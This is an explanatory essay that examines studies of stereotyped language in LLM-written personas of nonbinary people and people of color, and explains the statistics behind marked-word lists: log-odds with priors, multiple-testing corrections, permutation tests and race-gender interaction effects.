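Cheng and colleagues guess that these words, like the generally positive tone, came from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias. They also mention that the models may be reproducing modern attitudes, since ethnic stereotypes among people have become more frequent and less negative. Another possibility is that nonbinary people themselves often write about authenticity. Researchers could test the guess about OpenAI by giving the same prompts to a model before and after its safety training. If "authentic" became much more common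 only after the training, the guess would probably be right. Cheng and colleagues would still need the argument from Grice to show that the word does harm.

### A relevant answer to the prompt

Grice's maxim also supports the opposite view of the lists. Someone who asks for "a Latine nonbinary person" could have asked for "a person", so a cooperative listener assumes that the extra words matter. A reply about soccer and weekend plans might seem to ignore them.

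But the prompts for white men named an identity too, so this defense works only if some identities are more worth mentioning than others. Psychologists call this idea distinctiveness theory, and William McGuire and his colleagues at Yale found evidence for it in how people describe themselves. According to Macmillan Learning's *Distinctiveness Defines Identity*, children invited to talk about themselves mostly mention whatever makes them different from the people around them. Redheads mention their hair color, foreign-born children their birthplace, and minority children their race.

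A model that learned from Americans' descriptions of themselves could have learned the same pattern. It would mention heritage when describing people in a minority and freckles when describing white people, because being white sets few Americans apart.

Distinctiveness theory also fits where the words "gender" and "identity" appear better than markedness does. Both words are on the lists for nonbinary people from GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Neither is on any of the three models' lists for women, which are full of words about looks. Women are a marked group, but they are about half the population, so under distinctiveness theory they have no special reason to mention their gender. Nonbinary people are a small minority almost everywhere.

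But the theory predicts which traits people mention, not how they describe them. A redhead may mention red hair without comparing it to a sunset, but GPT-4 compared a Middle Eastern person's hair to desert sands. The theory doesn't explain "vibrant", "flowing" or "petite" either. McGuire also studied people describing themselves, long before language models existed, so applying his work to these lists is an extrapolation.

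### When treating groups differently is right

The simplest way for a developer to empty Cheng and colleagues' word lists would be to make models write about everyone in the same words. Cheng and colleagues don't propose this, and it could end up erasing people. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make a general case against that kind of equality. They begin with failures such as Google's Gemini producing images of racially diverse Nazis and Anthropic's Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. In their view, developers had confused fairness with ignoring differences between groups.

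Wang and colleagues define "difference awareness" as the ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. They reviewed 37 existing tests of fairness in language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They then wrote eight new tests, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, one asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest, a Lakota tribal member or a white American. In the other half, the right answer treats both groups alike.

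They score each test in two ways. Let *A* be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, in which the model picks the right group. Let *U* be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 that call for equal treatment, in which it singles out a group anyway. Then

difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *U*)

A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about a third on both. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero for difference awareness, even if it does well on older fairness tests.

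Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b were nearly perfect on two popular older tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased nearly always lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither men nor women were.

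*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a different explanation for such failures. It proposes that models can recognize relevant differences but have difficulty judging their implications at the same time, so they fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone equally. Ten models did significantly better across four sets of tests when they first identified any relevant differences and then made their decision in a separate step.

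This research shows that treating groups identically can be a mistake and that crude attempts to remove bias can make models less accurate, but it does not show that "heritage" belongs in a persona. Wang and colleagues do not discuss Cheng and colleagues' lists in their main text, and their questions have correct answers, which a request to describe an imagined person does not. They also warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation makes the differences between them seem rigid and legitimate, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues say about essentialism.

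### Why the lists may not settle it

Wang and colleagues put tests that compare what a model writes about different groups, when there is no correct answer, in a separate category called correlation tests. Their example compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Nobody has specified whether the model should reflect the jobs people actually have or the jobs they would have in a fairer world. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to measure difference awareness. By this standard, the persona lists can suggest what to investigate but are weak grounds for a conclusion.

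The lists also depend on which statistical test the researchers used, which groups they chose as the default and what they prompted the models to write. A word's frequency is also weak evidence of what it means in context. "Identity" would count equally in "my gender identity shapes everything I do" and "my gender identity is the least interesting thing about me", though only the first sentence is essentialist.

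A significant difference also doesn't show how many personas contain a word. Suppose "identity" appears 90 times in one group's 90 personas. It could appear once in every persona, which would suggest flattening, or three times in each of 30 personas and never in the other 60. Cheng and colleagues reported the share of each group's personas that contained "resilient" or "resilience", but published no such figures for "identity" or "heritage".

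These doubts could change how much readers conclude from the four short lists that combine a race with nonbinary identity. A different test is much less likely to overturn the finding that GPT-4 wrote a great deal about gender when it described nonbinary people as a whole.

### What 25 people thought of ChatGPT's stories

Another way to judge whether a description is stereotyped is to ask people, including members of the group. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed nine nonbinary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about stories by the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. The researchers generated the stories in February 2024 from four prompts, such as "Tell me a story about a person buying a car", and from versions that replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "non-binary person". They ran each prompt ten times with each wording,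 which gave 40 stories per wording.

The nonbinary characters' problems were mostly about their identity, especially being misgendered. The men worried about unemployment and the women about money. Even car shopping became about identity, with one character saying, "I'm non-binary, and my car choice reflects my values of sustainability and innovation". "Authenticity" was among the common descriptors only for nonbinary characters, which resembles the 2023 lists. "Resilience" or "resilient" was common for all groups, with 27 uses for women, 21 for nonbinary characters, 16 for men and 14 for characters whose gender the prompt didn't specify. Stories about college and job applications may call for resilience whoever the character is, so whether the word marks a group depends partly on the task.

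Several nonbinary and transgender participants found the stories about nonbinary characters condescending or stereotypical. One was offended and said the stories made the character "an object of struggle". Another thought such stories might persuade readers that trans people are overly sensitive. A third found them inauthentic but not necessarily offensive. Many of the women and men also noticed the stories' focus on identity. One man said the story was far more about being nonbinary than about buying a car, and one woman complained that nonbinary people are "not a mythical creature". But two men saw no problem, and one called the story line perfect.

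This is the most direct evidence that people from the group can find this style of writing demeaning. But some participants also objected to being left out. When the prompt said only "person", ChatGPT used "she" in 22 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronouns in three, so no character's pronouns identified them as nonbinary. Some nonbinary and transgender participants liked the more neutral tone of these stories, while three were offended by the stories' lack of diversity. A developer who responded only to the complaints about identity-focused stories could make the model leave nonbinary people out more often.

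Gaba and colleagues interviewed too few people to estimate how common any of these views is. The interviewers asked whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender and whether the text might be harmful, which probably encouraged criticism. The prompts never named a race, so the interviews can't show how Asian or Black nonbinary people would react to personas of their own group.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

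Whether the marked words are stereotyping or relevant depends partly on facts that researchers can check. The two readings lead to different predictions:

| Question | If the words are stereotyping | If the words are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people in the group use these words about themselves? | Much less often than models do | About as often |
| What happens when identity has little to do with the task, as in buying a car? | The words are still common | Most of them disappear |
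| How similar are a model's personas of one group? | Nearly all repeat the same few themes | They vary about as much as personas of white men |
| What happens if the prompt places the person where their race is the majority? | Nothing much changes | The model writes less about race and heritage |

The results could easily differ from word to word. For example, nonbinary people might often use "identity" when describing themselves, while Middle Eastern nonbinary people might hardly ever use "flowing" or "intricate" in their descriptions.

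All four questions depend on the words actually being more common for the group. If "identity" stopped being significant after a reasonable change to the test, the comparison group or the prompt, there would be less to explain. If the word were equally common for nonbinary people of every race, the pattern would not be intersectional. An easy first check would be to count how many of the 90 personas for each group contain the word.

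## How a word is tested for a difference between groups

The test behind Cheng and colleagues' word lists comes from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches, and they tried the obvious methods before proposing their own. Their main example is speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. This is a good example because most American readers know how the two parties talk about abortion and can tell when a method has gone wrong.

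### Why simple comparisons pick the wrong words

The crudest method is to subtract one party's count of a word from the other's. Republicans said more about abortion in those years, so "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words. Comparing each word's share of the party's total speech removes that problem, and "women" then appears as a Democratic word and "babies" as a Republican one, as expected. But "to" dominates the Democratic list and "the" dominates the Republican one.

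This happens because common words have more room to vary by chance. If "the" makes up 5% of a set of speeches, a chance change of 0.1 percentage points is not unusual. A word that makes up 0.05% can't rise by that much unless its frequency triples. Some researchers delete the most common words before comparing groups, but this would also remove "her", which is important in a debate about abortion. It would also leave in "Senate", which came out as a Democratic word only because senators say it so often.

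Ratios have the opposite fault and favor rare words. A word's odds are its count divided by the count of all other words. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times those of Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby", which seems a more informative word. One extra use of a rare word can double its count, and a word that only one party used has an infinite ratio. Lists ranked by ratio therefore fill up with oddities such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". "Bankruptcy" came up because a Democratic senator wanted to stop abortion clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to escape fines, but it is hardly the word that best sums up the party's position. Requiring a minimum number of uses doesn't help much, because the list then fills up with words that only just reach the minimum.

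### The log-odds ratio and its prior

Monroe and colleagues kept the ratio but divided it by a measure of its uncertainty. They also added some background text to both sides, to make the comparison more cautious. For personas, let T be the target set, such as all personas of Asian nonbinary people, and D the default set, such as all personas of white people. For any one word:

- *y*(T) and *y*(D) are the number of times the word occurs in each set.
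- *n*(T) and *n*(D) are the total number of words in each set.
- *α* is the number of extra uses of the word that the researcher adds to each set.
- *α*₀ is the total number of extra words, of all kinds, that the researcher adds to each set.

The log-odds ratio *δ* is then

*δ* = ln [ (*y*(T) + *α*) / (*n*(T) + *α*₀ − *y*(T) − *α*) ] − ln [ (*y*(D) + *α*) / (*n*(D) + *α*₀ − *y*(D) − *α*) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each bracket is the word's odds in one set after the additions. A positive *δ* means that the word is more frequent in the target set. Its variance, *σ*², is approximately

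*σ*² ≈ 1 / (*y*(T) + *α*) + 1 / (*y*(D) + *α*)

and the z-score is *δ* / *σ*. A rare word has small counts, so its variance is large and its z-score stays low even when its ratio is high. This is how the method keeps out words like "April".

The added words are called the Dirichlet prior, after a probability distribution over shares that add up to one. Monroe and colleagues call the prior informative when the added words have the same proportions as some larger body of text. Adding the same mixture to both sets makes them more alike, so it takes stronger evidence to count a word as different.

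In the Senate speeches, dividing by *σ* got rid of the obscure words but left "the", "of" and "not" too high on the lists. Monroe and colleagues then added a prior based on Senate speeches about all topics. In the Republican top twenty, "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be".

They judged each method mainly by whether its words made sense for a debate they already understood. That is reasonable, but it helps less with personas of Latine nonbinary people, where there is no agreed list of right answers. They also object that classifiers, which Cheng and colleagues used as a cross-check, work backward by predicting a speaker's party from the words, when the party influences the words.

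### One set of counts, two very different scores

The amount of background text matters a great deal. Suppose each of the fifteen groups in a study like Cheng and colleagues' has 90 personas of 100 words. "Heritage" appears 45 times in the target group's 9,000 words. White people are the default, and the word appears 30 times in their three groups' 27,000 words. The other eleven groups are the background, and it appears 300 times in their 99,000 words.

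The word "heritage" appears 5 times per 1,000 words in the target personas and 1.1 times in the default personas, so it is 4.5 times as frequent in the target set. The table shows the effect of adding the whole background to each set, and of adding a version scaled down to 1,000 words with the same proportions.

| | Prior of 99,000 words | Prior of 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "heritage" added to each set (*α*) | 300 | 3.03 |
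| Target rate per 1,000 words after adding | 3.19 | 4.80 |
| Default rate per 1,000 words after adding | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| Log-odds ratio (*δ*) | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Standard error (*σ*) | 0.077 | 0.226 |
| z-score | 2.6 | 6.2 |

The full background is eleven times as long as the target set, so it pulls both rates close to its own rate of 3 per 1,000. Compared with the smaller prior, it shrinks the log-odds ratio to about a seventh. The added uses also make the estimate look more precise, but they shrink the standard error only to about a third, so the z-score falls.

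"Heritage" passes the 1.96 threshold with either prior, but many words would pass with only one. For example, a word that occurs once per 1,000 words in both the default set and the background would appear about 9 times in the target group's personas if that group were no different. It would need 18 uses to reach significance with the 1,000-word prior, but 39 with the full background, which is more than four times the default rate.

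Monroe and colleagues chose a prior between these extremes, equal to 500 words per party per day, which is roughly what each party said each day on an average topic. In the invented example, a prior with as many words as the target set would give "heritage" a z-score of about 5.2.

Cheng and colleagues describe their prior as "the other texts in the dataset", without saying whether they scaled it down. Taken literally, the phrase means the full counts, which would not be unusual. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, used full counts to compare stories about Indian birth, wedding and death rituals that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in response to different prompts. But they used z-scores only to rank phrases, so low scores overall mattered less. Cheng and colleagues applied a cutoff, so the size of the prior directly affected which words made their lists.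 They released their code, so anyone can check whether they scaled the prior.

If the test did use the full counts, a word's absence from a list is very weak evidence that the model used it equally often for both groups. GPT-4 could have written "heritage" two or three times as often about Latine nonbinary people as about white people, and the word could still have missed the threshold.

A heavy prior makes the test more cautious about most words, but it can create a false difference when the two sets differ in size. Suppose a word occurs 400 times in the 99,000 words of background but never in either set. Its rate is zero in both sets, yet the formula gives a z-score of 2.2 in favor of the target, which is above the threshold. This happens because the same background counts are added to both sets, and they raise the estimated rate more in the target, which has 9,000 words, than in the default,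 which has 27,000. Giving each set a prior in proportion to its length removes this bias. A researcher who keeps the full counts should at least check that every word on the list has a higher raw rate in the target set.

### Testing two thousand words at once

A z-score above 1.96 occurs by chance about 2.5% of the time. A set of personas may contain 2,000 different words, so even if none of them really differed between the groups, about 50 would still score above 1.96.

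Cheng and colleagues require a word for a combined group to pass two comparisons, which reduces the number of words that pass by chance. But both comparisons use the same target personas, so a word that happens to be frequent in them is more likely to pass both. With sets the size of theirs, about 25 of the 50 words that pass one comparison by chance would also pass the other. If the comparisons were independent, only about one in 2,000 of the words tested would pass both by chance. Their paper's main text doesn't mention any correction for testing so many words.

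Those estimates assume a light prior. With a heavy prior, z-scores vary much less by chance and far fewer words pass the test, not counting those whose scores rise because the sets differ in size.

Checking whether a word passes in both models is a much better safeguard. If chance errors in GPT-4's personas are unrelated to those in text-davinci-003's, fewer than one word per group should pass in both by chance. This is a good reason to trust "identity", which passed in both models for two of the groups, more than "blend", which passed in only one model.

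Researchers can also correct the threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 2,000 words and an error rate of 5%, each word would need a p-value below 0.000025, or a z-score above about 4.1. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance is at work.) This makes a single false positive unlikely, but it also misses many real differences.

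Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less drastic method in 1995. It tolerates some false positives but limits the share of them that a researcher can expect on the final list. Let *m* be the number of words tested and *q* the share of false positives that the researcher will accept, such as 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the words by p-value, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position *k* with the limit *q* × *k* / *m*.
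3. Find the last position where the p-value is within its limit. Keep that word and every word before it.

With 2,000 words and *q* at 5%, the p-value limit is 0.000025 for the first word, 0.00025 for the tenth and 0.0025 for the hundredth. If the personas contain many real differences, the hundredth word needs a z-score of only about 2.8. If they contain none, the list will usually be empty. If a word must pass two comparisons, a researcher can use the larger of its two p-values.

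Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, used this correction in a study of how models treat users with different names. They asked three models for advice in Spanish in nine areas, including employment, health and law. Every request began with the user's name, which in Chile suggested a man or a woman and, in one part of the study, high or low social status. They then compared the nouns and adjectives in the replies and reported only the words whose differences between groups remained significant at 5% after the correction. In employment advice from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, "exceptional" and "quality" were associated with low-status names, and "personalization" and "timing" with high-status ones.

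Abeliuk and colleagues corrected for the number of words within each comparison, but not for the number of areas, models and measures. They therefore treat patterns across the nine areas as descriptive. For future studies, they recommend a hierarchical correction, which tests whole families of comparisons before the individual words within them.

Monroe and colleagues tried a different way to shorten lists that are too long. They used a prior with another shape, called a Laplace prior, which sets the difference for most words to exactly zero. They tested it on speeches in which senators congratulated sports teams from their home states, where the parties have little reason to differ. Only a handful of words still showed a difference, and those differences were tiny.

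### Words come in clumps

None of these corrections helps if the p-values are wrong. The variance formula uses only total counts, so it treats 9,000 words as 9,000 independent draws. But words in the same text are not independent, because a text that mentions heritage once is likely to mention it again.

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give an extreme example from 409 works of British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the texts by men, all in a single text, and 169 times in the slightly larger set of texts by women, in four texts. A chi-square test, which treats every word as a separate draw, gives a p-value below 0.0001, which would suggest that male novelists use the name more. A test that treats each text as one observation gives a p-value of 0.78.

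To find out how common this problem is, Lijffijt and colleagues took the first 2,000 words of each text and randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two sets. They then tested all 3,302 words that occurred at least 50 times, and repeated the whole process 500 times. Because the split was random, there was no real difference between the sets, so a sound test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01.

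The chi-square test's p-values failed this check for 57.6% of the words. Those of the log-likelihood ratio test, which also treats words as separate draws, failed for 65%. The p-values of three tests that use whole texts as the unit failed for between 3.6% and 4.8% of the words, all of them infrequent and concentrated in a few texts. These figures are the shares of words for which a test was unreliable, not the shares it wrongly called significant.

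Lijffijt and colleagues then repeated the experiment, randomly assigning individual words instead of whole texts. This time the chi-square test did not give excessively small p-values for any word, so the clumping of words within texts had caused the earlier ones.

They didn't test the log-odds method, but Monroe and colleagues report that a chi-square test selects almost the same words as their z-score without the informative prior, so the same fault very likely affects both. The fault is probably milder in personas, because a 100-word text has less room for repetition than a 2,000-word extract.

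When a test wrongly picks out a word, the supposed difference can also be easy to explain, which makes the error hard to notice. On the full texts, the chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.0001 for men using "I" more than women, while the text-based test gave 0.52. The chi-square test also picked out "back", "down", "out" and "up" as men's words. Lijffijt and colleagues point out that someone could easily take this as evidence that men are interested in spatial orientation. A researcher who sees "flowing" or "blend" on a list of marked words could likewise explain a difference that arose by chance.

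### Shuffling whole personas

One solution is a permutation test, which measures how large a difference can arise by chance when every text stays in one piece. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, sets out a version for comparing word frequencies. Applied to 90 personas of Asian nonbinary people and 270 of white people, it would work like this:

1. Calculate the difference in how often the two sets use "identity", with any measure.
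2. Write on a slip of paper, for each of the 360 personas, how many times it contains "identity" and how many words it has in total.
3. Shuffle the slips and deal 90 of them into a pretend target set and the other 270 into a pretend default set.
4. Calculate the same measure for the pretend sets.
5. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times.

The p-value is (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the number in which the pretend difference is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 24 of 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is 25 / 10,000, or 0.0025.

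Suppose the target personas use a word 12 times, the white personas never use it, and each persona has 100 words. If the target personas make up a quarter of the text, a test that treats words as separate draws gives a probability of less than one in ten million that all 12 uses would fall in them by chance, however the uses are spread. The permutation test gives a similar result if 12 different personas each use the word once. But if three personas each use it four times, only those three have to land in the target set by chance, which happens in about 1.5% of shuffles. The word would then pass a single test at the usual threshold, but it would be unlikely to pass after a correction for 2,000 words.

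Mildenberger tried the method on 1,844 transcripts of debates in the Irish parliament. He shuffled the labels so that the two sets no longer differed systematically. With the standard log-likelihood test, far more than 5% of the words still usually came out significant at the 5% level. With the permutation test, this happened in only a few of the shuffles.

The method assumes that texts in the two groups are similar in kind and length. This is fairly safe for GPT-4's personas, since Cheng and colleagues used the same prompts for every group and capped the length. The method also needs a lot of computing. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, so no word can meet the strictest limit in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for 2,000 words. Mildenberger recommends millions of shuffles, with a short first run to remove words that clearly don't differ.

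Personas written in answer to the same one of the six prompts may also resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and a simple shuffle doesn't fully account for this. For collections that mix tweets with newspaper articles, Mildenberger suggests shuffling labels only among texts of the same type. For personas, that would mean shuffling group labels only among answers to the same prompt.

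A bootstrap test also treats whole texts as the unit, but it keeps the groups separate. A researcher draws 90 personas at random from the 90 in the target set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They do the same with the 270 default personas, calculate the difference between the groups, and repeat the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the difference might change with a new batch of personas from the same model and prompts. Lijffijt and colleagues used a test of this kind, with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, for their final comparison of men's and women's fiction. Of the words that occurred at least 5,000 times in each set, 74 differed significantly.

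Testing many words and ignoring clumping both make Cheng and colleagues' lists too long. A heavy prior would shorten the lists overall, though a few words would score higher because the sets differ in size. The published lists don't show which effect is larger. A permutation test could account for both the prior and the clumping, because it works with any measure, including the z-score with whatever prior they used. Shuffling the personas between groups would show how high that score gets by chance, and this would replace the 1.96 threshold.

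Chance or a few repetitive personas could not plausibly explain the whole of GPT-4's long list of gender words for nonbinary people. The evidence for single words on the short lists for combined groups is much weaker.

### A significant difference can be tiny

Even a perfect test shows only that a difference is probably real, not that it is large. Suppose a word occurs 5.5 times per 1,000 words in the target set and 5 times per 1,000 in the default set. With 10,000 words about the target, 30,000 about the default, and no prior, the z-score is 0.6. With sixteen times as much text and the same rates, the z-score rises to 2.4, which puts the word on the list even though the model uses it at the same rate as before.

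In the fiction study, for example, women used "to" about 8% more often than men did. With 15.6 million words of text, even the bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.0001, so the difference is almost certainly real, but it is too small for any reader to notice.

The number of marked words therefore can't show that one model is more biased than another unless the researchers collected similar amounts of text from both. The order of a list also doesn't show which words are most distinctive. Cheng and colleagues put words that passed the test in both models first and then sorted by z-score, which favors common words such as "their" over rarer ones with a higher ratio.

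Mildenberger recommends using significance only to decide which words go on the list, then ranking them by effect size, which measures how big the difference is. He chooses the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, so each extra point means the ratio doubles. "Heritage" in the invented example would score about 2.2. Because this measure is unstable for rare words, he suggests adding one use of the word to each set.

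A bootstrap can also give a confidence interval for the effect size, which a z-score alone does not. A ratio of 4.5 with an interval from 3 to 7 would be strong evidence that a model writes about heritage far more for one group, while the same ratio with an interval from 1.1 to 18 would show only that there is probably some difference.

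## Whether the differences belong to the intersection or to race and gender separately

A word can pass a significance test for an intersectional group even if it reflects only race or only gender. For example, GPT-4 might use "gender" as often when describing white nonbinary people as when describing Black nonbinary people. Fixing that problem for nonbinary people in general would then also fix it for Black nonbinary people, but the same fix might miss words specific to the combination.

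Comparing each combined group with white people and with men doesn't account for patterns that "uniquely arise for personas at the intersections of social identity", although Cheng and colleagues write that it does. A hypothetical case shows why.

### Why passing both comparisons is not enough

Suppose a model uses the word "gender" 10 times per 1,000 words about nonbinary people and once per 1,000 words about everyone else, regardless of race. Cheng and colleagues' white comparison set includes white nonbinary people, so its average is (1 + 1 + 10) / 3, or 4 uses per 1,000 words, while the average for men is 1.

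At 10 uses of "gender", the personas of Black nonbinary people are far above both averages. The z-scores are 6.5 and 12.7, with 9,000 words per group and no background text added. The word goes on the lists for Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latine nonbinary people.

A stricter rule would compare Black nonbinary people separately with white nonbinary people and with Black men. This would keep "gender" off the list, but it still wouldn't prove an effect of the combination. Suppose a model writes "proud" once per 1,000 words about white men, twice about Black men, twice about white nonbinary people and four times about Black nonbinary people. The rate for Black nonbinary people is higher than both comparison rates, but only because being Black doubles the rate and being nonbinary doubles it again, with no added effect from the combination.

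Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM GerryMandering* that many tests of language models rely on a rule like this. They give the example of a model that rates women three points higher than Hindu men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the two effects add, a Muslim woman's ratings are five points from a Hindu man's (the long side of a right triangle whose other sides are three and four). That is farther than either identity alone would put her, even though neither identity changes the effect of the other.

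To measure how often this happens, Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets in which each identity had its own effect but combinations added none. The usual rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs of identities tested in each dataset, and at least one pair in every dataset.

### Measuring the interaction

The interaction is the part of a combined group's difference that remains after the separate effects of race and gender. For one word and four groups, let *r* be the word's rate in each group's personas. Then

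interaction = [ln *r*(Black nonbinary) − ln *r*(white nonbinary)] − [ln *r*(Black men) − ln *r*(white men)]

The first bracket is the effect of race among nonbinary people, and the second is the effect of race among men. If race has the same effect in both groups, the interaction is zero. The table applies the formula to "gender", "proud" and a third invented word, "radiant".

| Uses per 1,000 words | White men | Black men | White nonbinary | Black nonbinary | Interaction |
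|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gender" | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "proud" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| "radiant" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.69 |

The separate effects of race and gender predict 4 uses of "radiant" about Black nonbinary people, but there are 8. The word appears twice as often as predicted, so the interaction is the logarithm of 2. The interaction would be negative if the word appeared less often than predicted.

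Taking logarithms makes this a question about ratios, as in the log-odds test. Subtracting the raw rates instead gives one more use of "proud" per 1,000 words than the separate effects of race and gender predict. Either scale is acceptable, but researchers should choose one before they see the results. Rahul and colleagues subtract because Crenshaw wrote of harm greater than the sum of the separate harms, though they call this a working definition rather than the theory's own.

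A persona can still be harmful when the interaction between race and gender is zero. A persona of a Black nonbinary person may contain the stock vocabulary for both groups, which leaves less room for anything else about the person.

### Estimating it from whole texts

Researchers can estimate the interaction with a regression in which each persona is one observation:

ln(expected uses) = ln(length) + *a* + *b* × Black + *c* × nonbinary + *d* × (Black × nonbinary)

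Here "Black" is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person, and "nonbinary" is 1 for a nonbinary person and 0 for a man. Their product is 1 only for Black nonbinary people, so *d* is the interaction. The length term is included because longer personas have more room for the word. Extra terms could account for the six prompts.

A bootstrap can supply the error margin if researchers resample whole personas within each of the four groups and recalculate *d* each time.

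Interactions are much harder to detect than differences between two groups, because the estimate of an interaction combines the errors of four groups. With 90 personas of 100 words in each group, "radiant" would occur 72 times in the personas of Black nonbinary people, 18 times each for Black men and white nonbinary people, and 9 times for white men. Even if every use were independent, the z-score of the interaction would be only 1.4. The 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 5.2 times the predicted rate, so the data could not rule out that there is no interaction.

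The same word would easily pass the comparison with white people. If its rate for white women were also 1 per 1,000 words, the z-score would be almost 9. Researchers would need about 170 personas per group, instead of 90, for the interaction just to reach the usual threshold. With all fifteen groups, each word would have eight interactions, and correcting for thousands of tests would raise the threshold much further.

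Shuffling the group labels among personas does not help either. It removes the separate effects of race and gender along with the interaction, so it tests only whether identity matters at all. Rahul and colleagues keep the separate effects. They predict each answer from those effects, randomly flip the sign of the difference between the actual answer and the prediction, and add it back to the prediction. They repeat this 2,000 times to see how large an interaction arises by chance. On the artificial data, their method wrongly flagged 0.09 pairs per dataset. When they added interactions to the data, it found 84% of them.

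The method was designed for questionnaire ratings and assumes that each residual is as likely to be positive as negative. That isn't true for a word that is absent from most personas, so anyone applying the method to word counts should first test it on simulated data.

### What the published lists can show

The full word lists hardly support Cheng and colleagues' claim that their combined groups bring out words not found for race or gender alone. Every word on GPT-4's four lists for nonbinary people of color is also on its list for nonbinary people overall or for the racial group overall. For example, "intricate" and "garments" are on the list for Middle Eastern people, and "blend" is on the list for nonbinary people. The same is true of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. GPT-4's lists for women of color add only one word, "prints", for Black women.

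This doesn't rule out an interaction, though. Ghavami and Peplau asked students about women without specifying an ethnicity, but every persona in the 2023 study has both a race and a gender. The list for nonbinary people pools all five races, so a word common in only one of them can still get onto it, as "Latinx" did in GPT-4's personas.

Differences between the four lists are also weak evidence. "Gender" is on GPT-4's lists for Black and Latine nonbinary people but not on those for Asian or Middle Eastern nonbinary people, which could easily be due to chance. In the invented case, where "gender" is equally common in every nonbinary group, adding the full background counts would lower the z-score against white people from 6.5 to about 1.7. If the real z-scores for "gender" were that close to the threshold of 1.96, small chance differences could have put the word on only two of the lists.

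*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* has more useful lists because it includes white nonbinary people. It gives the ten most frequent marked words for each of the fifteen groups, from five open models released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows where some of these words appear.

| Word | Nonbinary groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| "identity", "gender", "binary" | All five | None |
| "pronouns" | Asian, white | None |
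| "traditional" | Asian, Middle Eastern, white | Asian men |
| "heritage" | Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern | Asian women and men, Middle Eastern women and men, Hispanic women |
| "resilience" | Black | Black women and men |
| "art" | Asian, Black | None |
| "latinx" | Hispanic | None |
| "tapestry" | Middle Eastern | None |

"Identity" and "gender" clearly go with being nonbinary, whatever the person's race. "Heritage" and "resilience" go with race.

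That leaves words like "art", "latinx" and "tapestry" as candidates for an interaction. "Latinx" would almost certainly pass a test for one, since the prompts said "Hispanic" and the models produced "latinx" anyway. But "latinx" is a gender-neutral form of "Latino" and "Latina", so its interaction mostly reflects English having a word for the combination. "Tapestry" is more interesting, because nothing in its meaning ties it to gender or the Middle East. Still, it may be the eleventh most frequent marked word for Middle Eastern women, which a top-ten list wouldn't show.

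The study also uses a regression to predict the number of marked words from race, gender and the type of prompt. Hispanic personas had significantly more marked words than white ones in four of the five models, and nonbinary personas had significantly more than male ones in one model. The regression has no term for combinations of race and gender, so it can't show whether Hispanic nonbinary personas had more marked words than the separate effects of race and gender predict.

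### Why "traditional" needs its sentence

Both senses of "traditional" probably occur in the newer personas too. In personas of white nonbinary people, the word probably appears in sentences like "I don't fit traditional gender roles", while in those of Asian men it more likely refers to customs, food or dress.

Counting the two senses of "traditional" together can create a false interaction between race and gender. Suppose a model uses the word to describe customs 4 times per 1,000 words for Middle Eastern people and once for white people, regardless of gender. It also uses the word to describe gender roles 4 times per 1,000 words for nonbinary people and never for men, regardless of race. The combined rate per 1,000 words is 1 for white men, 4 for Middle Eastern men, 5 for white nonbinary people and 8 for Middle Eastern nonbinary people.

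The formula gives ln(8/5) − ln(4/1), or −0.92, which suggests that the word is 60% less frequent than race and gender separately would predict. But neither sense of the word depends on the combination of race and gender. To avoid this error, researchers would have to read each sentence and count each meaning separately.

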